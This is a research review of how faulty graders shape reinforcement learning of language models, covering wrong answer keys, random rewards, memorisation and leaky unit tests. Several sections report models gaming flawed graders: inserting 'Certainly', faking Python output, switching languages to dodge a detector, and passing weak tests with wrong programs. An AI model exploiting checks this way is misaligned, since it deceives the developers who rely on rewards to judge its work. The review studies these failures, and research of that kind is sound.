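The wrong keys in this experiment were the model's own mistakes, so the model was likely to make them again. Suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts give the right answer, 4 give the wrong answer listed in the key, and 4 make other mistakes. The grader accepts only the four that match the key. Those four each receive an advantage of +1.73, and the other twelve, including the eight right answers, each receive −0.58.

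On the next pass, more rollouts will match the key. By the time 12 of the 16 match it, each remaining right answer receives −1.73, three times the earlier penalty. Once all 16 match, the group produces no update, so nothing on that problem corrects the mistake. Because the grader scores every rollout correctly against the key, the model learns the mistake as efficiently as it would learn a right answer.

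Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". In their runs, the average reward was 149 per cent higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, while the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, fell by 9 per cent. The high reward was a misleading sign of progress, because the wrong keys matched mistakes the model already tended to make.

Correct keys on other problems can counteract the loop, because all problems share the same parameters. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, describe the balance on a problem with a wrong key as

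$$\Delta = \gamma(1-\rho)G_c - \rho G_n$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of problems with wrong keys, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong keys. The factor $\gamma$ measures how much learning the right answer to one problem also favours the right answer to another. If $\Delta$ is positive, the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one, even where the key is wrong. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the advantages are equally large, this happens when fewer than a third of the keys are wrong.

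The result applies to early training and assumes the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong answer in the key. That assumption probably fails for many of Zhu and Kang's problems, which came from questions the model had got wrong. In Yang and colleagues' runs with half the keys wrong, the model's most common answers at first became more accurate on both the problems with correct keys and those with wrong keys. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind.

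Yang and colleagues also compared wrong answer keys that the model tends to produce with ones it almost never produces. A key that the model almost never produces wastes the problem but does not reward any particular mistake. They trained Qwen3 4B on 800 maths problems and averaged its scores over six maths tests. The untrained model scored 24.8.

| Share of wrong keys | Model almost never produces the key | Model produces the key |
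|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90 per cent of the keys wrong, the model still gained 11 points from the 80 problems with correct keys when the wrong keys were useless. When the wrong keys matched mistakes the model was making, it ended up below its starting point. With 30 to 70 per cent wrong, however, the two kinds of wrong key led to scores less than 2 points apart, so most of the loss in that range seems to come from having fewer usable problems. The gap was wider on science and general-knowledge tests, at 8 points with half the keys wrong.

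The uneven steps down the first column suggest that scores vary a good deal between runs. The test is also harsher than a fixed answer key would be, because Yang and colleagues chose the wrong key during training from the wrong answers the model had just given, so that it would match a rollout.

### Human mistakes in database queries

In practice, wrong answer keys often come from human error. Zhu and Kang studied such errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with queries in the database language SQL. They randomly sampled 600 training items. One researcher proposed a correction, another checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62 per cent.

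They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected items, for ten passes each. The grader ran the model's query and the reference query and accepted the answer if the results matched. The final test used 498 separate questions, 161 of which another company had already corrected. Training on the uncorrected items lowered scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points, depending on the model. PGFC did not reliably reduce this drop.

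This experiment matters because the errors are real and the models are much larger than in most other studies of noisy grading. But it doesn't show how much of the loss came from learning the annotators' mistakes. The uncorrected set had only 228 sound items, compared with 600 in the corrected one, and having fewer usable items would lower accuracy even if the model never reproduced a wrong query.

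### Graders with flaws that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied flaws in the grader instead of in the key. Their models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers could insert any flaw they liked and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, using new problems at every step and four rollouts per problem. These are the percentages of new test problems that each model solved in one attempt:

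| Grader | Outcome | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | Delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | Delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
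| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues use "delay" to mean that accuracy stays below that of the clean run but eventually reaches a similar level. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind its clean run when the grader rejected half of its right answers at random, so "delay" is a generous description of that result.

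The formula marker did little lasting harm because the model could stop using it and be graded correctly. Even a grader that rejected every right answer written in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused errors in the language detector, after which both models got better at arithmetic.

Rules that accepted wrong answers had more serious effects. When the grader accepted near misses, the model learned to produce them, and by about step 50 almost every rollout passed. Since the rollouts in nearly every group then received the same grade, there was little left to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. Rewarding the word "Certainly" led to a similar plateau. The model put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly worked through the sum correctly.

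Rewarding the word "python" taught the model to write something resembling a Python program and make up its output instead of calculating the answer. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.054.

To explain why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

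where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that an error-free grader would have given to answer $y_i$. A positive value means that answers containing the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They trained OLMo once for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a grader that accepted any answer containing the phrase.

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of answers before training and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2 per cent. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of answers. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89 per cent. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually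 led to a plateau. For instance, accuracy ended at 68 per cent with "to the result".

The main results held across three random seeds and also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, which Egashira and colleagues trained for 250 steps. But all the results come from one kind of arithmetic problem and from flaws that the researchers chose because they were easy to define.

### Why the error rate and J gave the wrong forecast

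The grader that accepted "reason step by" looked accurate before training. It never rejected a right answer and accepted about 13 per cent of wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.87. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a $J$ of 0.5, yet both models trained with it finished above 80 per cent. The grader that rejected English started with a $J$ close to zero, but training still recovered.

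Tracking $J$ throughout the run, as the error rates changed, would not have predicted the collapse either. A grader that accepts every right answer has $J = 1-\text{FPR}$, which can never be negative, so by Rad and colleagues' rule the "python" grader should have led to improvement or, at worst, random drift. The rule failed because $J$ compares right answers with the average wrong answer. Wrong answers containing "python" received the full reward every time, as right answers did, so the grades did not favour right answers over them.

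The overall error rate was also a poor guide to final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. They suggest that accepting near misses on both sides still steers the model towards the right value, while accepting them on only one side pushes it towards answers that are always too high or too low.

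The same grader can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect on it. But most of the rules that accepted near misses made its accuracy collapse, while they only made the other two models plateau. A developer would need to know which flaws a grader has and how often the model's answers already trigger them.

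Randomness made these flaws less harmful. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80 per cent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then recovered. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting the word and did almost as well as with clean grades. Right answers always pass, so when a flaw is unreliable they earn more reward on average than wrong answers that contain the trigger.

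### Whether the two views conflict

Defenders of the first view can reply that these findings do not contradict their results, because the harmful errors here are systematic. Rad and colleagues' own equation predicts no progress on a problem whose answer key is wrong. Egashira and colleagues' runs with random errors mostly fit the claim that such errors delay learning. Plesner and colleagues also warn that error rates alone do not describe the learning signal and that their results do not establish a general threshold for how much error is tolerable.

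This reply explains most of the apparent conflict. The measured losses also hardly differ at low error rates. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong keys, which is well within Plesner and colleagues' interval for 10 per cent noise, which extends to a loss of 3 points. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it gives little reason to think a few wrong keys are far more harmful than a few random flips.

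The two sides still disagree about which experiments resemble real training. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are the wrong model of grading errors, because most practical graders apply fixed rules and so repeat any mistake. If they are right, the findings on independent noise are correct but have limited use.

The two sides also disagree about whether a developer should prolong a disappointing run. In Zhu and Kang's runs with every answer key wrong, accuracy peaked at around step 200 and then declined, while clean training kept improving until about step 600. A developer could not have detected the problem from the reward, which was higher with the wrong keys than in clean training.

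Researchers who find lasting damage also disagree about whether training methods can compensate for wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang conclude that existing algorithms cannot. Yang and colleagues replaced suspect keys during training with the model's own most common answer. With half the keys wrong, this raised the average maths score from 35.5 to 41.9, even though the wrong keys matched mistakes the model was making.

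## The view that random rewards can improve a model

A grader that flips a coin has a $J$ of zero, so under Rad and colleagues' theory a model trained on its grades should only drift. This fits their own run with both error rates at 50 per cent, in which the model gained 0.6 points on Python problems. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the maths benchmark MATH-500 from coin-flip rewards, almost three-quarters of the 29.1 points it gained from correct grades. Researchers have since proposed three main explanations: the clipping rule in GRPO, memorised test problems, and abilities the model already had but seldom used.

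### Gains that depended on the model

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems, sampled 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
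| Wrong key | A most common answer that was marked incorrect | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Zhu and Kang later found right answers among the wrong keys, so that result is less surprising than it looks. The coin-flip rewards don't have this flaw. Shao and colleagues also varied the chance of a reward, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points at 70, 30 and 0.1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, only about one group in 63 contains a reward, so a batch of 64 problems averages about one group that changes the model.

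Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began improving with random rewards only after about 100 steps, and gained just 4.9 points on AMC. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards, although the OLMo models improved with correct answer keys.

### Why coin flips have no average direction

Advantages in a group sum to zero, and independent flips of the same coin favour no rollout over another, so each rollout's expected advantage is zero. The flips are also unrelated to what the answers contain, so the expected update before clipping is

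$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = 0$$

If 12 of 16 answers are right, a fair coin rewards about six right answers and two wrong ones, and penalises about as many of each. The two effects cancel, so random rewards would not improve a model just because most of the answers they reward are right.

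Random rewards could still improve a model on average, because the calculation describes the average step, not the average result. A model that starts at 13 per cent accuracy can lose at most 13 points but could gain more than 80. If a few runs happen to reach much higher accuracy, the average over runs can rise even though no step favours right answers. A gain that appears in nearly every run must have another cause.

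### Whether clipping supplies a direction

Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as that source. They split each batch of rollouts into eight updates, so clipping could take effect from the second one onwards. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward push of positive advantages but leaves the downward push of negative ones, and below the lower limit it does the reverse. Averaged over the coin flips, the push on a token therefore depends on the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and is proportional to

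$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if the ratio is below } 0.8\\ 0 & \text{if the ratio is between } 0.8 \text{ and } 1.2\\ -\mu & \text{if the ratio is above } 1.2\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the average positive part of the advantage, about 0.48 for a group of 16.

Clipping pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but unevenly. A rare token is pulled down after a tiny rise in probability, while a token at 85 per cent would have to reach 102 per cent, which is impossible, so its probability can rise freely. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write. In their runs, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

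One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python. Before training, 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers contained code, which the model could not run, so it made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, nearly half of the total gain.

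Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, this raised its score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Rewarding the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, but in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, accuracy collapsed when the grader accepted anything containing that word. The difference probably depends on how good each model's Python-style answers were to begin with.

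There is good evidence that bringing out a useful habit raises the score, but weaker evidence that clipping brings it out. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they saw no reliable improvement. However, two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third only deleted the clipping term, and its results varied widely, with some runs reaching high scores.

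Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times with the same model, data and main settings, and found nearly the opposite. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

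That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because the larger part averages out to zero. The sum of random steps grows roughly with the square root of their number, while the sum of steps in a constant direction grows in proportion to their number. A consistent push one-seventeenth as large could therefore match the random part after about 300 updates. The gains without clipping are better evidence, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for improvement.

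Chen and colleagues also tested whether random rewards improve a model by making it more certain of its answers. The entropy of the model's output fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of each kind, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving.

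Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. With the centred advantage, a perfect grader gives the right answers a total advantage of $n(G-n)/G$, while random rewards give them zero on average. Chen and colleagues call the difference the damage. For a group of 16, the average damage is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right.

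This helps explain why accurate models fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why they would improve. Less damage means only that a model loses less of the training signal a perfect grader would have provided. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with two right answers out of 16 has the same expected damage as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that wrongly accepted answers account for a smaller share of the damage in strong models, but the right answers still receive no positive advantage on average.

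Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Oertell and colleagues that attributed the reported gains to how researchers ran and evaluated the experiments. In Oertell and colleagues' tests, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems before. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered 2 per cent correctly.

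The same pattern appears in competition problems from different years. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20 per cent of the AIME problems from 2024 and none of those from 2025. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, the rewards other than the correct key had effects ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each year has only 30 problems.

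Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random to test the models on problems they could not have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and validated it on another 300, in separate experiments with five and ten calculation steps. The correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, because exact matches were too rare to learn from. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Coin-flip rewards led to small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step ones.

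This rules out the idea that random rewards improve a mathematically strong model on any maths task. It is weaker evidence for memorisation, because the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with many decimal places, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with those. Wu and colleagues also rely on clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers, so the gains Chen and colleagues found without clipping are a problem for that explanation too.

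A low starting score may explain part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they put the question in the model's official chat template, the fixed text that marks the parts of a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to the score it could already reach without the template. Shao and colleagues had noticed a similar sensitivity to the prompt, finding that even meaningless placeholder text could raise the untrained model's score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a broader concern about before-and-after comparisons when they checked the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardised evaluations.

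Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answer keys, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that Qwen was learning to go straight from a familiar question to a memorised answer.

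Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain carried over. Much of the gain carried over up to layers 18 to 20, but the amount dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. Scaling the activity of selected neurons in these layers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the test sets they considered contaminated.

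These experiments show that a particular part of the network matters for the newly correct answers, but not that the answers came from memory. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but better reasoning could produce the same change. MinervaMath, one of their two main test sets, showed some of the largest gains from spurious rewards, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4 per cent of the set's questions in Wu and colleagues' test. The perplexity measurements come from training on wrong keys, which contain some information about the answers, so they may not apply to coin flips.

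Chen and colleagues claim that memorisation can't explain the gains, because random rewards also helped a model outside the Qwen family. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 in 100 steps. Its updates then became extremely large, and its accuracy fell sharply. The model also improved when trained with clipping. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs that both the base model and the stronger model had seen MATH-500, so this result can't rule out memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, did not show similar gains in their runs, which suggests that memorisation alone is not enough to produce them.

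### Abilities already present in a checkpoint

Synthetic problems are a better test of whether memorisation is necessary. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems and took checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its original training. They trained each checkpoint with reinforcement learning for 500 steps, using either correct or random rewards.

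An early checkpoint, trained on 34 billion tokens, gained less than one point from either correct or random rewards. By the end of general pretraining, at about 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5 per cent of the problems. Training this checkpoint with correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average, while training it with random rewards instead raised it by 4.3. The next checkpoint had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture with more task-focused material. It started at 13.5 per cent and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards.

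These gains can't come from recalling leaked test questions, but they varied widely. Four of the eight runs from that last checkpoint finished between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent and accounted for most of the average gain. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Random rewards can produce large improvements from some starting points, but they are an unreliable way to train a model.

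Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' idea that a model benefits because its own answers are already good. They generated one set of answers with the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another with the checkpoint 5 billion tokens later. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, using identical random rewards and 16 runs per combination.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
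|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is much more reliable for the answers written by the later checkpoint. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, one of the 16 runs rose by 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 on average.

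In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent after training on these inputs with random rewards. When they removed the instruction as well, its accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. They ran each version 32 times and report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since the inputs contained no problems to solve, the improvement probably came from a change in how the model responds to a maths instruction.

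Mao and colleagues call the level of performance a checkpoint can reach with further training its "reachability". The concept fits the results better than clipping or memorisation alone, but it doesn't explain why random rewards improve a checkpoint, because high reachability under random rewards only means that they do. Mao and colleagues accept that the cause may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers the model could already find. Measuring pass@k would help to check this, because a model that had only become more reliable should do little better than the original checkpoint when both have many attempts.

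Mao and colleagues prove that a coin-flip reward carries no information about which answers are correct. This holds for each training run, but a developer can still obtain a better model by doing many runs and keeping the best one. Picking the best of 32 runs requires a test with correct answers, so the developer is using accurate grades to select the model, even though none were used to train it.

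Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and say the random-reward gains on Qwen do not reflect "genuine capability improvements". In their conference summary, they recommend using spurious rewards as a control when testing new training methods. With this control, the apparent gain from correct grades on MATH-500 falls from 29.1 points over the untrained model to 7.7 points over the model trained on coin flips.

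### Adding small noise to correct grades

Reward dithering uses randomness in a more limited way. The trainer keeps the correct grades and adds to each a small random number drawn from a distribution with an average of zero. *ReDit* (2025), which introduced the method for language models, presents it as a remedy for the unstable updates and slow learning that accept-or-reject rewards can cause.

Its largest effect is on groups in which every answer has the same grade. If that grade is $c$ and the added noise is $\epsilon_i$, the rewards are $c+\epsilon_i$, and GRPO gives

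$$A_i = \frac{(c+\epsilon_i)-(c+\bar\epsilon)}{s_\epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon_i-\bar\epsilon}{s_\epsilon}$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ and $s_\epsilon$ are the average and standard deviation of the noise in the group. The original grade disappears, and so does the scale of the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives advantages as large as noise ten times smaller, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software often adds to avoid dividing by zero.

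In an evenly split group, by contrast, the grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, so noise of 0.05 changes each advantage of +1 or −1 by only about 0.1. But in unanimous groups, which Bay and Yearick's estimate suggests are common, dithering produces full-strength random updates. With the centred advantage, these updates would shrink along with the noise.

*ReDit* reports that dithering matched ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps, and did about 4 per cent better after similar amounts of training. It suggests that the noise helps by smoothing the updates and encouraging exploration when the grades give no direction. In a unanimous group, however, the noise before clipping does not push the model in any direction on average, for the same reason that coin flips don't, so any benefit from those groups has to come from random exploration or side effects of the algorithm.

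These figures come from the method's developers, and the random-reward studies above do not replicate them. Some caution is also warranted because random updates in unanimous groups may explain why separate flips did more harm than whole-group flips in Plesner and colleagues' experiment. DAPO skips unanimous groups, so if dithering did better than DAPO under otherwise equal conditions, that would be evidence that the random updates themselves help.

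## Whether the errors of real graders are independent

The "rate, not fate" theory assumes independent noise, but Zhu and Kang argue that most practical graders repeat their mistakes. Repeated errors could still resemble random noise if they fell on unrelated answers, so that no particular mistake by the model was often rewarded. Researchers have begun to measure how far this is true of maths checkers, unit tests and model judges.

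### Maths checkers

For *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (September 2026), Esther Xin collected 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to problems from three maths datasets. Four rule-based graders compared each final answer with the dataset's answer key. The strictest required an exact match, and another ignored differences in spacing and typesetting. The other two compared numerical values, and one of them also handled fractions, percentages and lists.

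Xin measured how much errors cluster with the intraclass correlation

$$\rho = \frac{B-W}{B+(k-1)W}$$

where $B$ measures how much the error rate varies between groups, $W$ measures how much errors vary within a group, and $k$ is the group size. The correlation is about zero if errors in the same group are no more alike than errors in different groups. It is one if every group consists entirely of errors or has none. Xin's estimate is 0.530, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.560. At that level, eight grades reveal as much about the grader's error rate as $8/(1+7\times0.53)=1.70$ independent ones. A smaller sample from a compressed 7-billion-parameter model gave a correlation of 0.657.

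The correlation also depends on how the model writes its answer. It was 0.469 for fractions, 0.664 for intervals and 0.685 for square roots, but about zero for answers with units. A value near zero doesn't prove that errors are random. A grader that rejected every answer with a unit would be predictable, but its error rate wouldn't vary between groups, so the correlation wouldn't reflect the pattern.

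Some of the clustering may come from the difficulty of the problems, as Xin acknowledges. A grader can't wrongly reject anything in a group of eight wrong answers, so false negatives concentrate on easier problems even if they are random. But if the FPR and FNR were the same for every problem and errors were otherwise independent, the correlation could never exceed the larger of the two rates. A correlation of 0.53 would require a grader that misjudged more than half of either the right answers or the wrong ones.

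A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't explain what counts as an error. Xin had people label 5,556 answers as right or wrong, but used those labels for a different experiment. The correlation comes only from comparing the graders' verdicts with the answer key, and it is unclear how Xin distinguished right answers that the grader rejected from ordinary wrong answers. If some ordinary wrong answers count as errors, the correlation partly measures how often the model fails the same problem repeatedly. That happens often, since about 65 per cent of groups received eight identical grades. The correlation of 0.530 is therefore a weak estimate of how strongly grading errors cluster.

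Even if the estimate is right, clustering within a group threatens the theory less than it sounds. With the centred advantage, the expected update depends only on each answer's own chance of a wrong grade, so correlation between errors changes only how they are distributed across groups. Under a standard model of clustered errors (the beta-binomial) with an FPR of 5 per cent, a correlation of 0.53 would cut the share of all-wrong groups with at least one false acceptance from about a third to about 12 per cent. But each affected group would contain about three false acceptances on average instead of one.

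The theory fails when the error rate differs between answers that are equally right or equally wrong, as it did with the "python" grader. The differences between answer forms suggest that maths checkers also favour some answers in this way, although Xin did not train a model to see what it would learn from them.

### Unit tests

Weak unit tests are common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang cites a 2026 audit by Rajan of two public coding benchmarks, in which between 25 and 28.5 per cent of the tasks checked accepted at least one wrong solution. In July 2026, Zhang tested what happens when a model trains on such tests. He preregistered the main analyses before collecting the data.

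The experiment used 250 MBPP problems. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the other, it had to pass about 105 extra tests from a stronger suite called MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and five random seeds. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. A program counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

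On 292 new problems, the Qwen model trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Even the upper end is well below the 1.5-point loss that the study had set in advance as acceptable. But training raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, the other test set, so a loss of 0.74 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

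The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed in the Qwen runs, from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 per cent in the last. However, the runs were short. The published counts imply about 32,000 attempts across the five runs, or roughly three passes through the problems, while Plesner and colleagues made about 33 passes.

The false positives were concentrated on certain problems. Before training, Chuyifei Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. In the Qwen runs, this share predicted which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for difficulty. On the 77 problems that the check had flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 per cent on the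 other 173. The three models also tended to exploit weak tests on the same problems, which suggests that the false positives depend more on the tests than on the quirks of any one model.

A review of all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs found real bugs in only 47.6 per cent, with an interval from 36.4 to 60.5. Most of the rest failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. By this count, about 7 per cent of all rewarded programs contained a real bug that the original tests had missed. The share of real bugs was 45.4 per cent for DeepSeek and 62.8 per cent for Llama, whose programs received the least thorough review. These figures are exploratory, and the Qwen figure fell from 68.8 per cent as successive versions of the review rules excluded more cases.

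### How a small average loss can hide a local one

Within a group, the update favours false positives as much as correct programs. This does little harm on most problems, because nearly all accepted programs are correct. But on problems where every program accepted in the initial check was a false positive, only 14.9 per cent of groups with mixed grades contained a correct program. In the rest of those groups, the update could only reinforce wrong programs. On problems where the check found no false positives, 98.8 per cent of groups with mixed grades contained a correct program.

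Averaging over many problems dilutes any resulting loss. Of the 128 new MBPP problems, 47 had weak original tests. The Qwen model trained with the stronger tests finished 1.60 points ahead on these 47 problems and 0.03 points ahead on the other 81. A loss of 1.60 points on 47 problems lowers the average over all 292 test problems by only 0.26 points.

This comparison shows how harm could stay hidden, but it is weak evidence that harm occurred. Chuyifei Zhang chose it after seeing the data, and five problems account for 60 per cent of the gap. In the DeepSeek runs, the model trained on the weaker tests instead finished 1.39 points ahead on such problems.

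The models did not seem to learn new ways of passing the tests during training. Before training, they already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the problems with persistent false positives, and the weak tests accepted these outputs. The training reward was also misleading, because it was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stronger ones, although the models performed about equally well on new problems.

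### Model judges that change their minds

A model judge can make both random errors, when it samples its verdict, and recurring ones, such as a preference for confident wording.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The median across questions was 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, but the worst question reached 56 per cent. The judges were almost perfectly consistent on many questions and close to guessing on a few, so no single error rate fits every question. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the two judges' averages to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent.

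These figures probably overstate the random variation in ordinary grading, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. The order of the two answers also changed at random between calls, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would appear inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answers labelled as first on 21 of the 29 questions. It had also written those answers, so it may have been favouring its own style rather than the first position, though either preference would be a stable bias.

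The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. Differences between repeated scores of the same answer accounted for 44.7 per cent of the variance, partly because the answers differed little in quality and their scores averaged over 9. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also reports that scores bunch near the top of the scale and vary with the random seed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences, so random variation matters more when scores are bunched.

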